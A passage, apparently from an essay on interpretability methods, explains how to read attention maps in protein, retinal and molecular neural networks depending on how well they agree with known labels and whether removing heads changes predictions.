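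Researchers can still use an attention map for discovery if it agrees closely with known relationships but the heads have no measurable effect on the prediction. Thorstenson's contact predictor, for example, is useful because it finds contacts in new proteins, whether or not ESM-2 needs those heads. But researchers can't present the map as the reason for a prediction. They also shouldn't yet conclude that the network doesn't use the heads unless someone has removed them together with possible substitutes and confirmed that the outcome measure could have detected a change.

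When attention agrees poorly with the labels but clearly affects the predictions, the network depends on something the labels leave out. The low-scoring heads in RumiFold are an example, and so is the retinal network's attention outside the lesions, to the extent that its predictions depend on those areas. The network may be using a real relationship that nobody has recorded, or a shortcut that will fail on new data. Telling these apart requires tests on new data, such as the altered molecules that McCloskey and colleagues used to check which atoms their networks relied on. A better match with the labels wouldn't make the explanation more faithful in this case, because the labels don't describe what the network is doing.

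If agreement is low and removal has no effect, the map isn't useful evidence about either the relationships or the prediction. The network could still represent the relationships in its value vectors or feed-forward layers, or in the same attention weights combined differently, as Shin and colleagues found with the infection paths.
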